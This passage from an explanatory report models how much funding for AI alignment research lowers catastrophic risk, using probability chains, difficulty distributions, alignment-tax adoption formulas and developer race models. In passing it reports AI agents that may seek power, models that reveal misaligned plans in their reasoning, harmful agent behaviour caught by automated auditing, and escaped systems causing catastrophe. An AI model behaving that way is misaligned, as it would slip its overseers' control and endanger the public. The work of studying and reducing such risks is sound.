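Soares argues that splitting the argument into more steps lowers the estimate, because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%. That produces 12.5% with three steps and 1.6% with six. His own estimate was 77% on a three-premise version of the argument and 69% on the full one. Carlsmith's three-premise version gives 4.6%, slightly less than his six-premise version, though he tried to keep the two consistent. The number of steps may well bias these estimates, but it can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares thinks alignment is much harder than Carlsmith does, and he expects society to respond badly to early failures.

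Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require several separate things to happen, and that the skill is in choosing steps that match the real uncertainties. Soares suggests writing survival as a chain as well. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. If research made the technical problem manageable in another 10% of cases, survival would rise by 300 basis points, more than twice the effect of a ten-point change in Carlsmith's chain. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three. That makes 22.5% a lower bound on survival, just as the product of Carlsmith's own chain is a lower bound on catastrophe, and an estimator can learn something from building both.

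Another objection is that the steps are not independent. Multiplying is still valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but people find it hard to imagine that those steps have happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that two failures each have a 10% chance in a careful world and a 70% chance in a careless one. Each failure has a 40% chance overall, so multiplying the two gives 16% for both. The true chance of both is 25%, because the first failure is evidence of a careless world, which raises the chance of the second to 62.5%.

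Carlsmith considered revising his disempowerment premise for a similar reason. Soares had argued that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not take over. If the probability of disempowerment rose from 40% to 60%, the total probability of catastrophe would be 7.7%, and the ten-point cut in alignment difficulty would lower it by 193 basis points instead of 128.

The chain also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith mentions systems that people deploy by accident or build out of scientific curiosity, and he excludes catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* lists three other kinds of risk: malicious use, structural pressures such as arms races, and accidents in complex systems. Leaving these routes out changes the estimate of total risk more than the estimate of how much research reduces it. If other routes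 add three percentage points of risk that the research doesn't affect, the absolute reduction is still about 128 basis points, but the relative reduction falls from 25% to 16%. The absolute figure changes only if the research also affects the other routes, for example by making AI systems more obedient to malicious users.

### Networks of arguments

A network can represent several routes to catastrophe at once and include research as a separate part. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a network of the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Shah. Each node is a claim or a quantity, such as the rate of progress in hardware, and an arrow means that one node's answer affects another's. A central node represents whether the world gets misaligned high-level machine intelligence, where "high-level"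 means able to do almost all the economically relevant information processing that humans do. The world avoids this if nobody builds such machines, developers align them in advance, or people correct problems as they go.

The model gives each research agenda its own conditions for success. Iterated distillation and amplification, for example, trains an AI system to imitate a person working with AI assistants, then uses the improved system as the assistant in the next round. This agenda succeeds only if the research finishes before the machines arrive, the resulting systems are competitive in cost and ability, and the training objective is safe even when a system satisfies it perfectly.

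With invented probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50% for these conditions, the agenda succeeds 10% of the time. Funding that raises the chance of finishing in time from 50% to 60% raises the chance of success to 12%. If something else would independently prevent misalignment 60% of the time, the funding lowers the probability of misaligned machines from 36% to 35.2%, or 0.8 percentage points. A single chain of conditions would not account for this overlap between solutions.

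If every node had a number, the software could estimate the probability of each type of catastrophe by running a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. It could also show how the benefit of an alignment strategy changes if hardware improves faster. But the project had not collected those numbers from outside experts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that researchers disagreed about what some of the terms meant, so they would have been answering different questions. The team began instead with an exercise in which people sort cards labelled with the terms into groups, and had tried it only internally.

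The team was also unsure how long each agenda would take, what partial success would be worth, and how one agenda might help another. Research on how models work internally was especially hard to place because it supports several agendas. To illustrate what it needed from researchers, the team described a hypothetical agenda with a 5% chance of producing a workable procedure within five years, or 20% with more resources. An estimator could use that 15-point difference directly when calculating how funding changes risk.

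Even a complete network could overstate the effect of research, because the arrows in MTAIR don't have to represent causes. If an agenda succeeded, the forecast probability of catastrophe would fall partly because the success would be evidence that alignment had been easy all along. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions using Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each event depends on others. To use this method, the modeller must specify which arrows are causal.

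Jackson and colleagues find that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Quantitative models are more developed for narrower dangers such as cyberattacks. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes a model that divides an attack scenario into the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm done. Experts then estimate how much AI changes each factor. A commenter doubted that this was better than asking experts for the total damage directly, since attackers would multiply if an attack became profitable and defenders would respond to their losses. Jakub Krys, who worked on the model, answered that experts in its workshops had preferred narrow questions. Their preference supports the individual estimates but doesn't address the commenter's worry about combining them.

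*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) used language models to turn written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into Bayesian networks in minutes instead of weeks. Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary. This speed makes it practical to compare many people's arguments, but someone still has to judge how much a given piece of research would change the probability of each step.

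## Modelling how hard the problem is

After splitting a catastrophe into steps, as Carlsmith did, an estimator must still judge how much a piece of research changes the probability of one of them. One way is to guess how much research the problem needs in total. This guess is called a difficulty distribution, and it assigns probabilities to the number of researcher-years needed to solve the problem. The estimator compares it with the research stock, which is the useful alignment research accumulated by a given date. The chance of success is the probability that the problem needs less research than the stock.

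### Logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the standard model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). A problem is solved once the total work on it reaches a threshold D, and any less work achieves nothing. Nobody knows D beforehand, so the chance of success rises gradually with the work done. The model is meant for one-off problems that are hard to compare with others, such as building an economical fusion reactor. As a rough test, a problem counts as having unknown difficulty if no tenfold range has more than about a 30% chance of containing D.

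The simplest distribution for such a problem is flat on a logarithmic scale, so that D is as likely to lie between 10,000 and 20,000 researcher-years as between 100,000 and 200,000. If D lies somewhere between x and y, the chance that z researcher-years are enough is

P(z) = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Doubling z adds ln 2 to the top of the fraction, so every doubling of the stock adds the same amount to the chance of success. The slope of the curve is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x)), so one more researcher-year is worth half as much when the stock is twice as large. The whole-field models have the same curve, but there it follows from the assumption that people do the most valuable work first, while here it follows from ignorance about D alone.

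Suppose that the field has done 5,000 researcher-years of work without solving the problem. If people would have recognised a solution, D must be above 5,000. Suppose also that D is at most 10 million, and that the stock will reach 20,000 by the time powerful AI makes a solution necessary. The chance of success by then is ln(4) ÷ ln(2,000), or 18.2%. Another 100 researcher-years add

ln(20,100 ÷ 20,000) ÷ ln(2,000) = 0.00066

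or about 6.6 basis points. This is only the M(n) of the chain from money to risk, so the fall in risk will be smaller.

The upper limit of 10 million is mostly a guess, but it has only a modest effect. Raising it to 100 million lowers the gain from 6.6 basis points to 5.0, and cutting it to 1 million raises the gain to 9.4. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) measures tractability as p ÷ ln(y ÷ z), where p is the chance of a solution by the time the stock reaches y. The logarithm seldom changes the result by more than a factor of about ten, but p can bring it close to zero if the problem is probably impossible. The lower limit also has little effect. If everyone were sure that no solution would come before 10,000 researcher-years, the gain would be 7.2 basis points.

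The choice of a logarithmic scale matters far more. If the distribution is instead flat on an ordinary scale from 5,000 to 10 million, 90% of the probability lies above a million, and the same 100 researcher-years add only 0.1 basis points. At the other extreme, someone certain that D is 20,050 would expect the extra work to raise the chance of success from zero to 100%.

People who can't name an upper limit could use a Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. After z researcher-years without success, the chance that the next researcher-year solves the problem is α ÷ z. Setting α to 1 gives a 50% chance that doubling the total researcher-years will solve it, and the gain in the example becomes 12.4 basis points. But a Pareto distribution assumes the problem can certainly be solved, and Cotton-Barratt thought an upper limit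 was easier to estimate sensibly than α.

All of these versions treat past failure as evidence about how hard the problem is. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a researcher who divides limited effort among approaches of unknown quality, so an approach can fail either because the problem is hard or because the approach is bad. If much of the first 5,000 researcher-years went into approaches that were never going to work, those years are weaker evidence about D than the calculation assumes.

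Some evidence suggests that whole fields of research also show logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed a similar pattern. This evidence matters if alignment turns out to be many small problems with no single threshold. But Cotton-Barratt also describes a study that counted leading contributors and found a logarithmic pattern only in mature fields. In new fields, the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If the returns to alignment research followed a square root and the chance of success by the deadline were still 18.2%, the extra 100 researcher-years would add 9.1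 basis points to that chance.

### Why the stock at the deadline counts

Using today's stock of 5,000 in the example would give ln(5,100 ÷ 5,000) ÷ ln(2,000), or 26 basis points, which is four times the correct figure. The extra work changes the outcome only if D is between 20,000 and 20,100. If D is 5,050, the extra work produces a solution sooner, but the field would have found one before the deadline anyway.

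Solving some problems earlier is worth a lot. Cotton-Barratt estimates that extra research on nuclear fusion returns $22 for every dollar spent, because each year of having a solution would be worth a trillion dollars. An alignment method, however, is worth most when powerful AI arrives. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) therefore models the gain from extra safety work as proportional to 1 ÷ x, where x is all the work people will do before they need the solution.

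If x is uncertain, the estimator should average 1 ÷ x rather than divide by the average x. Suppose the stock at the deadline is equally likely to be 10,000 or 30,000. The gain is 13.1 basis points in the first case and 4.4 in the second, so the average is 8.7. Using the average stock of 20,000 would give 6.6.

The size of today's stock of research matters if research attracts more research. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the field grows in proportion to the work already done. An extra 100 researcher-years today raises the stock by 2%, and it is still 2% higher at the deadline. By then, the extra 2% amounts to 400 researcher-years and changes the estimated probability by 26 basis points. He thinks this assumption is probably unrealistic, and uses the two models as opposite extremes. The assumption seems more plausible for a programme that recruits and trains researchers than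 for a single technical result.

The Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group, turned this method into an online calculator, which *How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced in 2015. Users enter three numbers:

- the total existential risk from AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do
- the share of that risk that a field twice as large would avert
- the size of the field when risky systems arrive

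If doubling the field averts a share q of the risk R, and returns are logarithmic, one more person in a field of N averts about R × q ÷ (N × ln 2). With invented inputs of R = 10%, q = 10% and N = 10,000, one more person averts about 1.4 microdooms. In the example with 20,000 researcher-years, the corresponding value of q is 11%, because doubling the final stock would solve the problem in 11% of the cases where it would otherwise remain unsolved.

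The calculator's makers expected its answers to be correct to within a few orders of magnitude. One user said the tool had only replaced one confusing question with two others, though a second found the new questions much easier to have intuitions about. Another user objected that early work is worth more per person, and that adding people near the end may achieve little because some tasks can't be done in parallel. The reply was that this probably changes the answer by less than a factor of ten, since a field that ends up larger was probably also larger along the way. In a later funding proposal, the Global Priorities Project planned a fuller model and expected that estimating its inputs would be a major part of the work.

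### S-shaped curves

A logarithmic curve is steepest at the start. On an S-shaped curve, early work adds little, work in the middle adds most, and late work adds little again. A simple example is

P(z) = z⁴ ÷ (z⁴ + m⁴)

where m is the stock that gives a 50% chance of success. The table sets m at 100,000 researcher-years and compares this curve with the logarithmic one. The gains are from 100 extra researcher-years, in basis points.

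| Stock at the deadline | Chance of success, logarithmic | Gain, logarithmic | Chance of success, S-shaped | Gain, S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 13.1 | 0.01% | 0.04 |
| 20,000 | 18.2% | 6.6 | 0.16% | 0.3 |
| 50,000 | 30.3% | 2.6 | 5.9% | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | 39.4% | 1.3 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 300,000 | 53.9% | 0.4 | 98.8% | 0.2 |

At a stock of 20,000, the S-shaped curve makes the extra work worth about a twentieth as much. The curves also differ on how one funder's money affects the value of another's. Other people's research makes yours less valuable on the logarithmic curve, but more valuable on the lower half of the S-shaped curve. In that case, a grant that looks worthless alone could be a good one as part of a large joint effort.

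One reason to expect an S-curve is that some of the work may be long but predictable. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a step of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine work. The task can't succeed with less than 1,000 units of effort, and the first units beyond that may be especially valuable. Alignment might similarly need a long period of testing and repair after researchers know roughly what to do. Another reason, mentioned earlier, is that a researcher may achieve little without a team. If so, a logarithmic curve would underestimate the effect of a hundredfold increase in talent, as a commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* argued. In the example, going from 5,000 to 500,000 researcher-years gives a 61% chance of success on the logarithmic curve and 99.8% on the S-curve.

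Someone who uses a steep S-shaped curve is claiming to know the difficulty of alignment to within a factor of a few. If the curve's midpoint, m, could be anywhere from 5,000 to 10 million, with each doubling equally likely, then averaging over the possible curves brings the gain at 20,000 back to about 6.6 basis points.

### Worlds where research changes nothing

In his slides *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, Garfinkel describes "bumper" scenarios, where things go well whatever people do, "waterfall" scenarios, where they go badly whatever people do, and "tightrope" scenarios in between, where the outcome depends on people's efforts. He recommends that those working on safety mostly assume a tightrope scenario. This is sensible advice for choosing a project, because the choice makes little difference in the other two. But to estimate how much the project lowers the total risk, one must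 still multiply its effect in a tightrope scenario by the probability of being in one.

If t is the chance that existing methods are already enough and i is the chance that no amount of research would be enough, the gain in the example becomes (1 − t − i) × 6.6 basis points. If these two possibilities and the third, that more research is needed and could be enough, are equally likely, the gain is 2.2 basis points.

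The 5,000 researcher-years without a solution rule out only solutions that people would have recognised, so they have not ruled out t. Methods in use today might work on much more capable systems, and nobody can test this yet.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, from March 2023, described a similar range. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques, such as training models on human feedback, were largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe was possible but a substantial scientific effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, the safety problem was essentially unsolvable. The company did not commit to any of the three, and expected safety research to have the most effect in the intermediate scenarios. It also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour by current models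 gives little evidence for distinguishing t from i.

Even in a pessimistic scenario, research could lower the risk by showing that nobody should build advanced AI systems. Anthropic described its role in that scenario as collecting this evidence and raising the alarm. The benefit would come from governments and companies deciding to stop, so a curve for the chance of solving alignment doesn't include it. An estimator who expects this benefit has to add it separately.

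### The dispute over difficulty

Much of the recent argument refers to a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which compares alignment with other achievements. Its five levels are trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP (a famous open problem in computer science) and impossible. Dearnaley (2026), in *How hard a problem is alignment*, tried to attach numbers to them, mostly by asking AI models for rough estimates:

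- Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries.
- Apollo took about 3.5 million, counting all the rocketry that led up to it.
- Work on P versus NP has taken 3,000 to 6,000 so far.
- Alignment and safety research has taken 3,600 to 27,000 so far, with a middle estimate of 10,000.

The comparison is uneven, because the steam figure covers only safety work and the Apollo figure covers the whole programme. Researcher-years also don't measure every kind of difficulty. P versus NP has taken less work than steam engine safety, but it may need a new idea that more funding can't reliably produce. A commenter objected that a person-year now achieves more than one did in the 1800s. Dearnaley replied that his estimate of the remaining work already allowed for this, since he had based it mainly on the past five years of progress.

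Dearnaley thinks alignment is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than the Apollo program. He guesses that the field is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding routine work. With a stock of 10,000, being 10% done implies a D of about 100,000. He expects the stock to grow about 2.5-fold in five years at the present growth rate, or fourfold if the field grows by 50% a year.

Taken literally, these figures produce a sharp threshold. Suppose D lies between 30,000 and 3.5 million, evenly on a logarithmic scale. A stock of 25,000 researcher-years in five years then has no chance of success, and adding 100 more doesn't change that. With the faster growth, the stock reaches 40,000, which has a 6% chance of success, and the extra 100 add 5.2 basis points. Dearnaley's guesses are far too rough to justify an estimate of zero, but with such a threshold, whether one more project matters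 depends on how fast the whole field grows.

Two researchers at Anthropic have drawn different lessons from recent models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to make a model misbehave in a difficult scenario and another judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, even as the company scaled up the kind of training that many had expected to cause trouble. Simple fixes often worked. For example, after Anthropic added training data aimed at one type of harmful behaviour by AI agents, the rate of that behaviour fell to nearly zero and was still that low in January 2026.

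In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) thinks that current models are mostly well aligned, but that the field has so far faced only the easy versions of its problems. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. The misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to detect, often because the model described its plans in its written reasoning. If alignment required only training away such behaviour, Hubinger would place its difficulty at the trivial or steam engine level, but he considers the Apollo level very possible.

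The good news has changed Hubinger's view only a little. At the start of 2024, he gave a 5–10% chance that the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, would cause catastrophic misalignment. He gave a 10–15% chance that later training would bring out misaligned personas, and a 20–25% chance that training on long real-world tasks would produce agents that seek power. By late 2025, he had lowered his estimate for the first stage to 1–5%. He still worried most about training on long real-world tasks, and said that developers had not yet done enough of it to test that risk.

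Leike also thinks aligning superhuman systems is an unsolved problem, and reports little progress in 2025 on hard tasks where success is difficult to judge. He is more hopeful because he thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest. Hubinger supports that plan but says that aligning the automated researcher might require solving some of the hard problems, and warns that there may not be enough time if everything is left until the end.

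In the model, accepting Leike's argument means assigning more probability to low values of D and expecting a larger stock at the deadline, since AI systems would also contribute research. The table shows invented weights for an optimist and a pessimist, loosely based on the two views. Neither researcher has published such a distribution.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods are enough | 20% | 5% |
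| D is 5,000 to 100,000 researcher-years | 60% | 20% |
| D is 100,000 to 10 million | 15% | 60% |
| No amount of research is enough | 5% | 15% |
| Gain from 100 more researcher-years at a stock of 20,000, in basis points | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Gain from 100 more at a stock of 200,000, in basis points | 0.16 | 0.65 |

At a stock of 20,000, the optimist values extra research three times as highly as the pessimist does, because the field is working in the range where a solution probably lies. If AI labour takes the stock to 200,000, the optimist expects the field to have finished that range, and the pessimist values extra research four times as highly as the optimist does. Optimism about alignment can therefore be a reason to fund more research or less, depending on how much research will happen anyway. Someone who moved all their probability to the top row would see no value in extra research.

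People disagree about how much the AI labour adds to the stock. A commenter on Leike's post argued that human science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Subtle misjudgements could then spread unnoticed through the whole research process. If the commenter is right, 180,000 researcher-years of AI work might count as far fewer in the model, and the extra human research would keep more of its value.

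The problem may also get harder over time. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), AI models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes. In the model, this would mean that D rises while people work on the problem. If D doubled before the deadline, the chance of success in the original example would fall from 18.2% to 9.1%. The extra 100 researcher-years would still add 6.6 basis points, because the gain depends only on the proportional increase in the stock.

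Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. He describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". His view puts much of the probability on scenarios where effort decides whether a catastrophe happens. However, an estimator can't credit the whole reduction to research, because part of it depends on governments cooperating.

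## Estimating whether developers will use the result

A method that solves alignment lowers the risk only if the developers who matter use it in time. This adoption probability, A in the chain from money to risk, depends heavily on how much developers must give up to use the method, so a round value such as 50% may be far off. Developers may also respond to a safer method by building more dangerous systems, which would cancel part of the benefit.

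### The alignment tax

*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) uses "alignment tax" for what developers lose by insisting on aligned systems. markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, a system loses all its performance when it is aligned, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. The forum entry *Alignment tax* summarises Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax as getting developers to pay it and reducing it. A project that reduces the tax on a known method affects the risk only through A, because it produces no new method.

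Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written in 2022 when Leike worked at OpenAI, separates three costs:

- A performance tax is the ability that a system loses when developers align it.
- A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, such as researchers' time and payments for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release.

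Leike measures the performance tax by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30% (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3), although Leike's post gives 40%. For the development tax, Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and by 2022 OpenAI could align a similar model in three months. Leike warned that this trend would not simply continue, because more capable models would eventually need different methods.

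Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But the tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of the same size, which were hard to use because they weren't trained to help. Developers will probably adopt a method like this, but they also have a commercial reason to invent it themselves. An estimator who sets A near 100% for such a method should usually lower M, because someone else would probably have produced it in time.

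Developers can accept a much higher alignment tax on AI systems that do alignment research, since those systems don't have to attract customers. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

### Adoption as a function of the tax

One way to turn a tax into a probability is to express everything in months of delay. A performance tax fits this scale too, because a weaker system is roughly equivalent to an older one. Suppose that a developer adopts a method if the delay is smaller than what it is willing to accept, and that the estimator is unsure exactly how much that is. A simple formula is

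A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((T − hL − E) ÷ u))

- T is the tax, in months.
- L is the developer's lead over its nearest rival, in months.
- h is the share of that lead the developer would give up for safety.
- E is the further delay it would accept because of outside pressure, such as a law, possible lawsuits or demands from customers.
- u is the estimator's uncertainty, in months.

The table uses invented values of h = 0.5 and u = 1.

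| Tax | Three-month lead, no pressure | Three-month lead, pressure worth two months | Nine-month lead, no pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 62% | 92% | 97% |
| 3 months | 18% | 62% | 82% |
| 6 months | 1% | 8% | 18% |

With a three-month lead and no pressure, cutting the delay the method causes from three months to one makes adoption 3.4 times as likely, which multiplies the research's effect on the risk by 3.4. Cutting the delay from six months to three raises the probability of adoption by 17 percentage points, because a three-month delay would still use up the whole lead. With a nine-month lead, that second cut raises the probability by 64 points.

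Only one developer can be in the lead. If a company is level with its nearest rival, L is zero, and it has a 27% chance of adopting even a one-month method without outside pressure. Money spent on E, including on building influence over developers in advance, may therefore help a time-consuming method more than further technical work would.

The threat of catastrophe may create little of this pressure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers deciding whether to deploy a powerful system or wait. In the model, a catastrophe harms everyone equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when developers compare their options. They race as they would without the risk, however large it is. This result depends on the risk being the same whoever deploys. If a careful developer's system would be safer than its rival's, the size of the catastrophe does affect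 their decisions.

Legal liability is different because it falls on one company and so doesn't cancel out. But nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, so a law would have to penalise smaller harms or unsafe conduct beforehand. An estimator who expects liability to raise E should name the conduct that a court could punish before a catastrophe.

A formula based on lost usefulness also leaves out office politics, habit and disagreement about whether a method works. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* calls lost usefulness an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but possibly less than half of the explanation. The uncertainty u should therefore probably be large, which flattens the curve and makes adoption less predictable, both for methods that sacrifice little usefulness and for those that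 sacrifice a lot.

### How many developers have to adopt

If five developers each independently adopt a method with probability 0.9, the chance that all five adopt it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten developers, it is 35%. If the probability is 0.5 for each of five developers, it falls to 3%. The imaginary team in the first section lowered the risk by 0.75 basis points with A at 50%. If five developers each had that probability and all of them had to adopt the method, the reduction would be 0.05 basis points.

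The developers' decisions are probably not independent, since a law or a frightening accident would affect all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a law that makes all five developers adopt the result, and that without it each has an 80% chance of adopting it, independently of the others. Each developer's overall chance of adopting the result is then 90%, but the chance that all five adopt it is 66%, compared with 59% if their decisions were fully independent.

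Whether every developer needs to adopt the method depends on where the catastrophe could come from. In the table, the baseline risk is 25%, the method makes any system that uses it completely safe, and four of the five developers use it. The fifth has 5% of the market.

| Where the risk comes from | Risk that remains | Reduction, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| The least careful developer sets the whole risk | 25% | 0 |
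| Each developer adds an equal, independent risk | 5.6% | 1,941 |
| Only the winner of the race can cause a catastrophe, and the chance of winning follows market share | 1.25% | 2,375 |

The last row suits a world where the first company with very powerful AI can prevent the others from building dangerous systems. If a single escaped system could cause the catastrophe at any time, one of the other rows is more realistic. The first row is an extreme case because it includes no benefit from having fewer dangerous systems.

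This choice also affects what a funder should pay for. Raising each developer's probability of adopting a method from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the chance that all five adopt it by 18 points, but increases the expected market share covered by only 5 points. Making a method cheap enough for everyone is therefore worth much more if the risk depends on the least careful developer than if it depends on the market share covered.

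The number of developers can also grow after a model's release. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to undo whatever alignment method its makers used. If openly available models gain a dangerous ability a few months after the leading companies' models do, an alignment method that every leading company adopts protects the world only for those months, unless the leaders' systems can defend against the later ones.

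### Races between developers

Developers can do more than adopt or reject a method, the two options considered so far. They can choose how much safety to give up, and they watch their rivals when they choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

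Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it already wins one time in n, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (en)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ ÷ (en), or zero if μ is at least en. The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results for four cases.

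| Teams, enmity and μ | Disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Disaster is less likely when teams are less hostile to each other, and when winning depends more on capability than on cutting corners (a high μ). Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. But when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make disaster less likely, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

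The most disputed result of this model is that the race is always safest when developers don't know each other's capabilities. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead produces a large advantage. In an earlier version, they found that making capabilities public lowers the risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners nearly guarantees a win. An estimator should be wary of any adoption figure that depends on whether developers know how close their rivals are.

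Armstrong and colleagues did not include alignment research in their model, but it is easy to add by assuming that safety level s reduces a team's capability by τs instead of s, where τ is the alignment tax. The balance point becomes s = μ ÷ (τen), so halving the tax doubles the level of safety. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, halving the tax from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 80% to 60%. Each team still gives up the same amount of capability, τs, so the whole benefit of the research goes into safety. The same holds in the other two information cases, until safety reaches its maximum.

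*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a market in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms moves resources towards speed, and beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. If a firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too. Adoption by one leading developer would therefore be worth more than its market share.

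*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons to race: impatience, harm that falls on other people, and competition for the prize. Liability mainly addresses the harm to others, so a firm facing full liability could still race for the other two reasons.

### When cheaper safety pays for speed

In the extended version of Armstrong's model, research has its full benefit because teams choose only how safe to be. Robert Trager and colleagues have built models in which developers also choose how capable their systems will be, and part of the benefit disappears.

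In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ):

p = b × Xₚ^β

s = a × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety. The constants a and b measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and α and β measure how quickly their returns diminish. θ is the safety tax. If θ = 0.5, 1% more performance lowers the odds of safety by about 0.5%. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer loses d if there is one. In the main version, each developer adds an independent risk.

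Alignment research would raise a. Suppose two identical developers have α = β = θ = 0.5, b = 1 and d = 1, and computing power costs 1 per unit. Suppose also that a is set so that each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, for a total risk of 19%. If research doubled a and neither developer changed its spending, the risk would fall to 10.2%. But in the new equilibrium, where neither developer can gain by changing its plans alone, both spend 30% less on safety and 24% more on performance. The risk falls only to 12.6%, so their response cancels 27% of the benefit. With a safety tax of θ = 1 and the same starting risk, it cancels 42%.

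These inputs are invented, and Jensen and colleagues studied the price of computing power, not the value of research. They checked their conclusions numerically for many combinations of inputs but did not prove them in general. They found that cheaper computing power makes identical developers safer only if θ is below α ÷ β. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to be careful. A moderate subsidy to a somewhat more careful developer often raises the risk, because a rival that falls behind cuts back on safety to keep up. Funding only the most responsible company could therefore make disaster more likely.

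A related model by Trager and four colleagues covers what happens after a safety breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that a company can use the breakthrough to make the same system safer, or to build a more capable system at the same risk. Competition pushes companies towards the more capable system, which can cancel the safety benefit entirely. But if companies are already building systems so capable that going further would be prohibitively expensive, they can't convert safety into performance, so any safety improvement lowers the risk.

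Safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already going as fast as they can and wouldn't respond to safer methods by speeding up. But they are also the least likely to accept an alignment tax, so this applies mainly to methods that impose almost none. Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is highly unlikely to raise the total risk, because in the model this happens only under quite restrictive assumptions.

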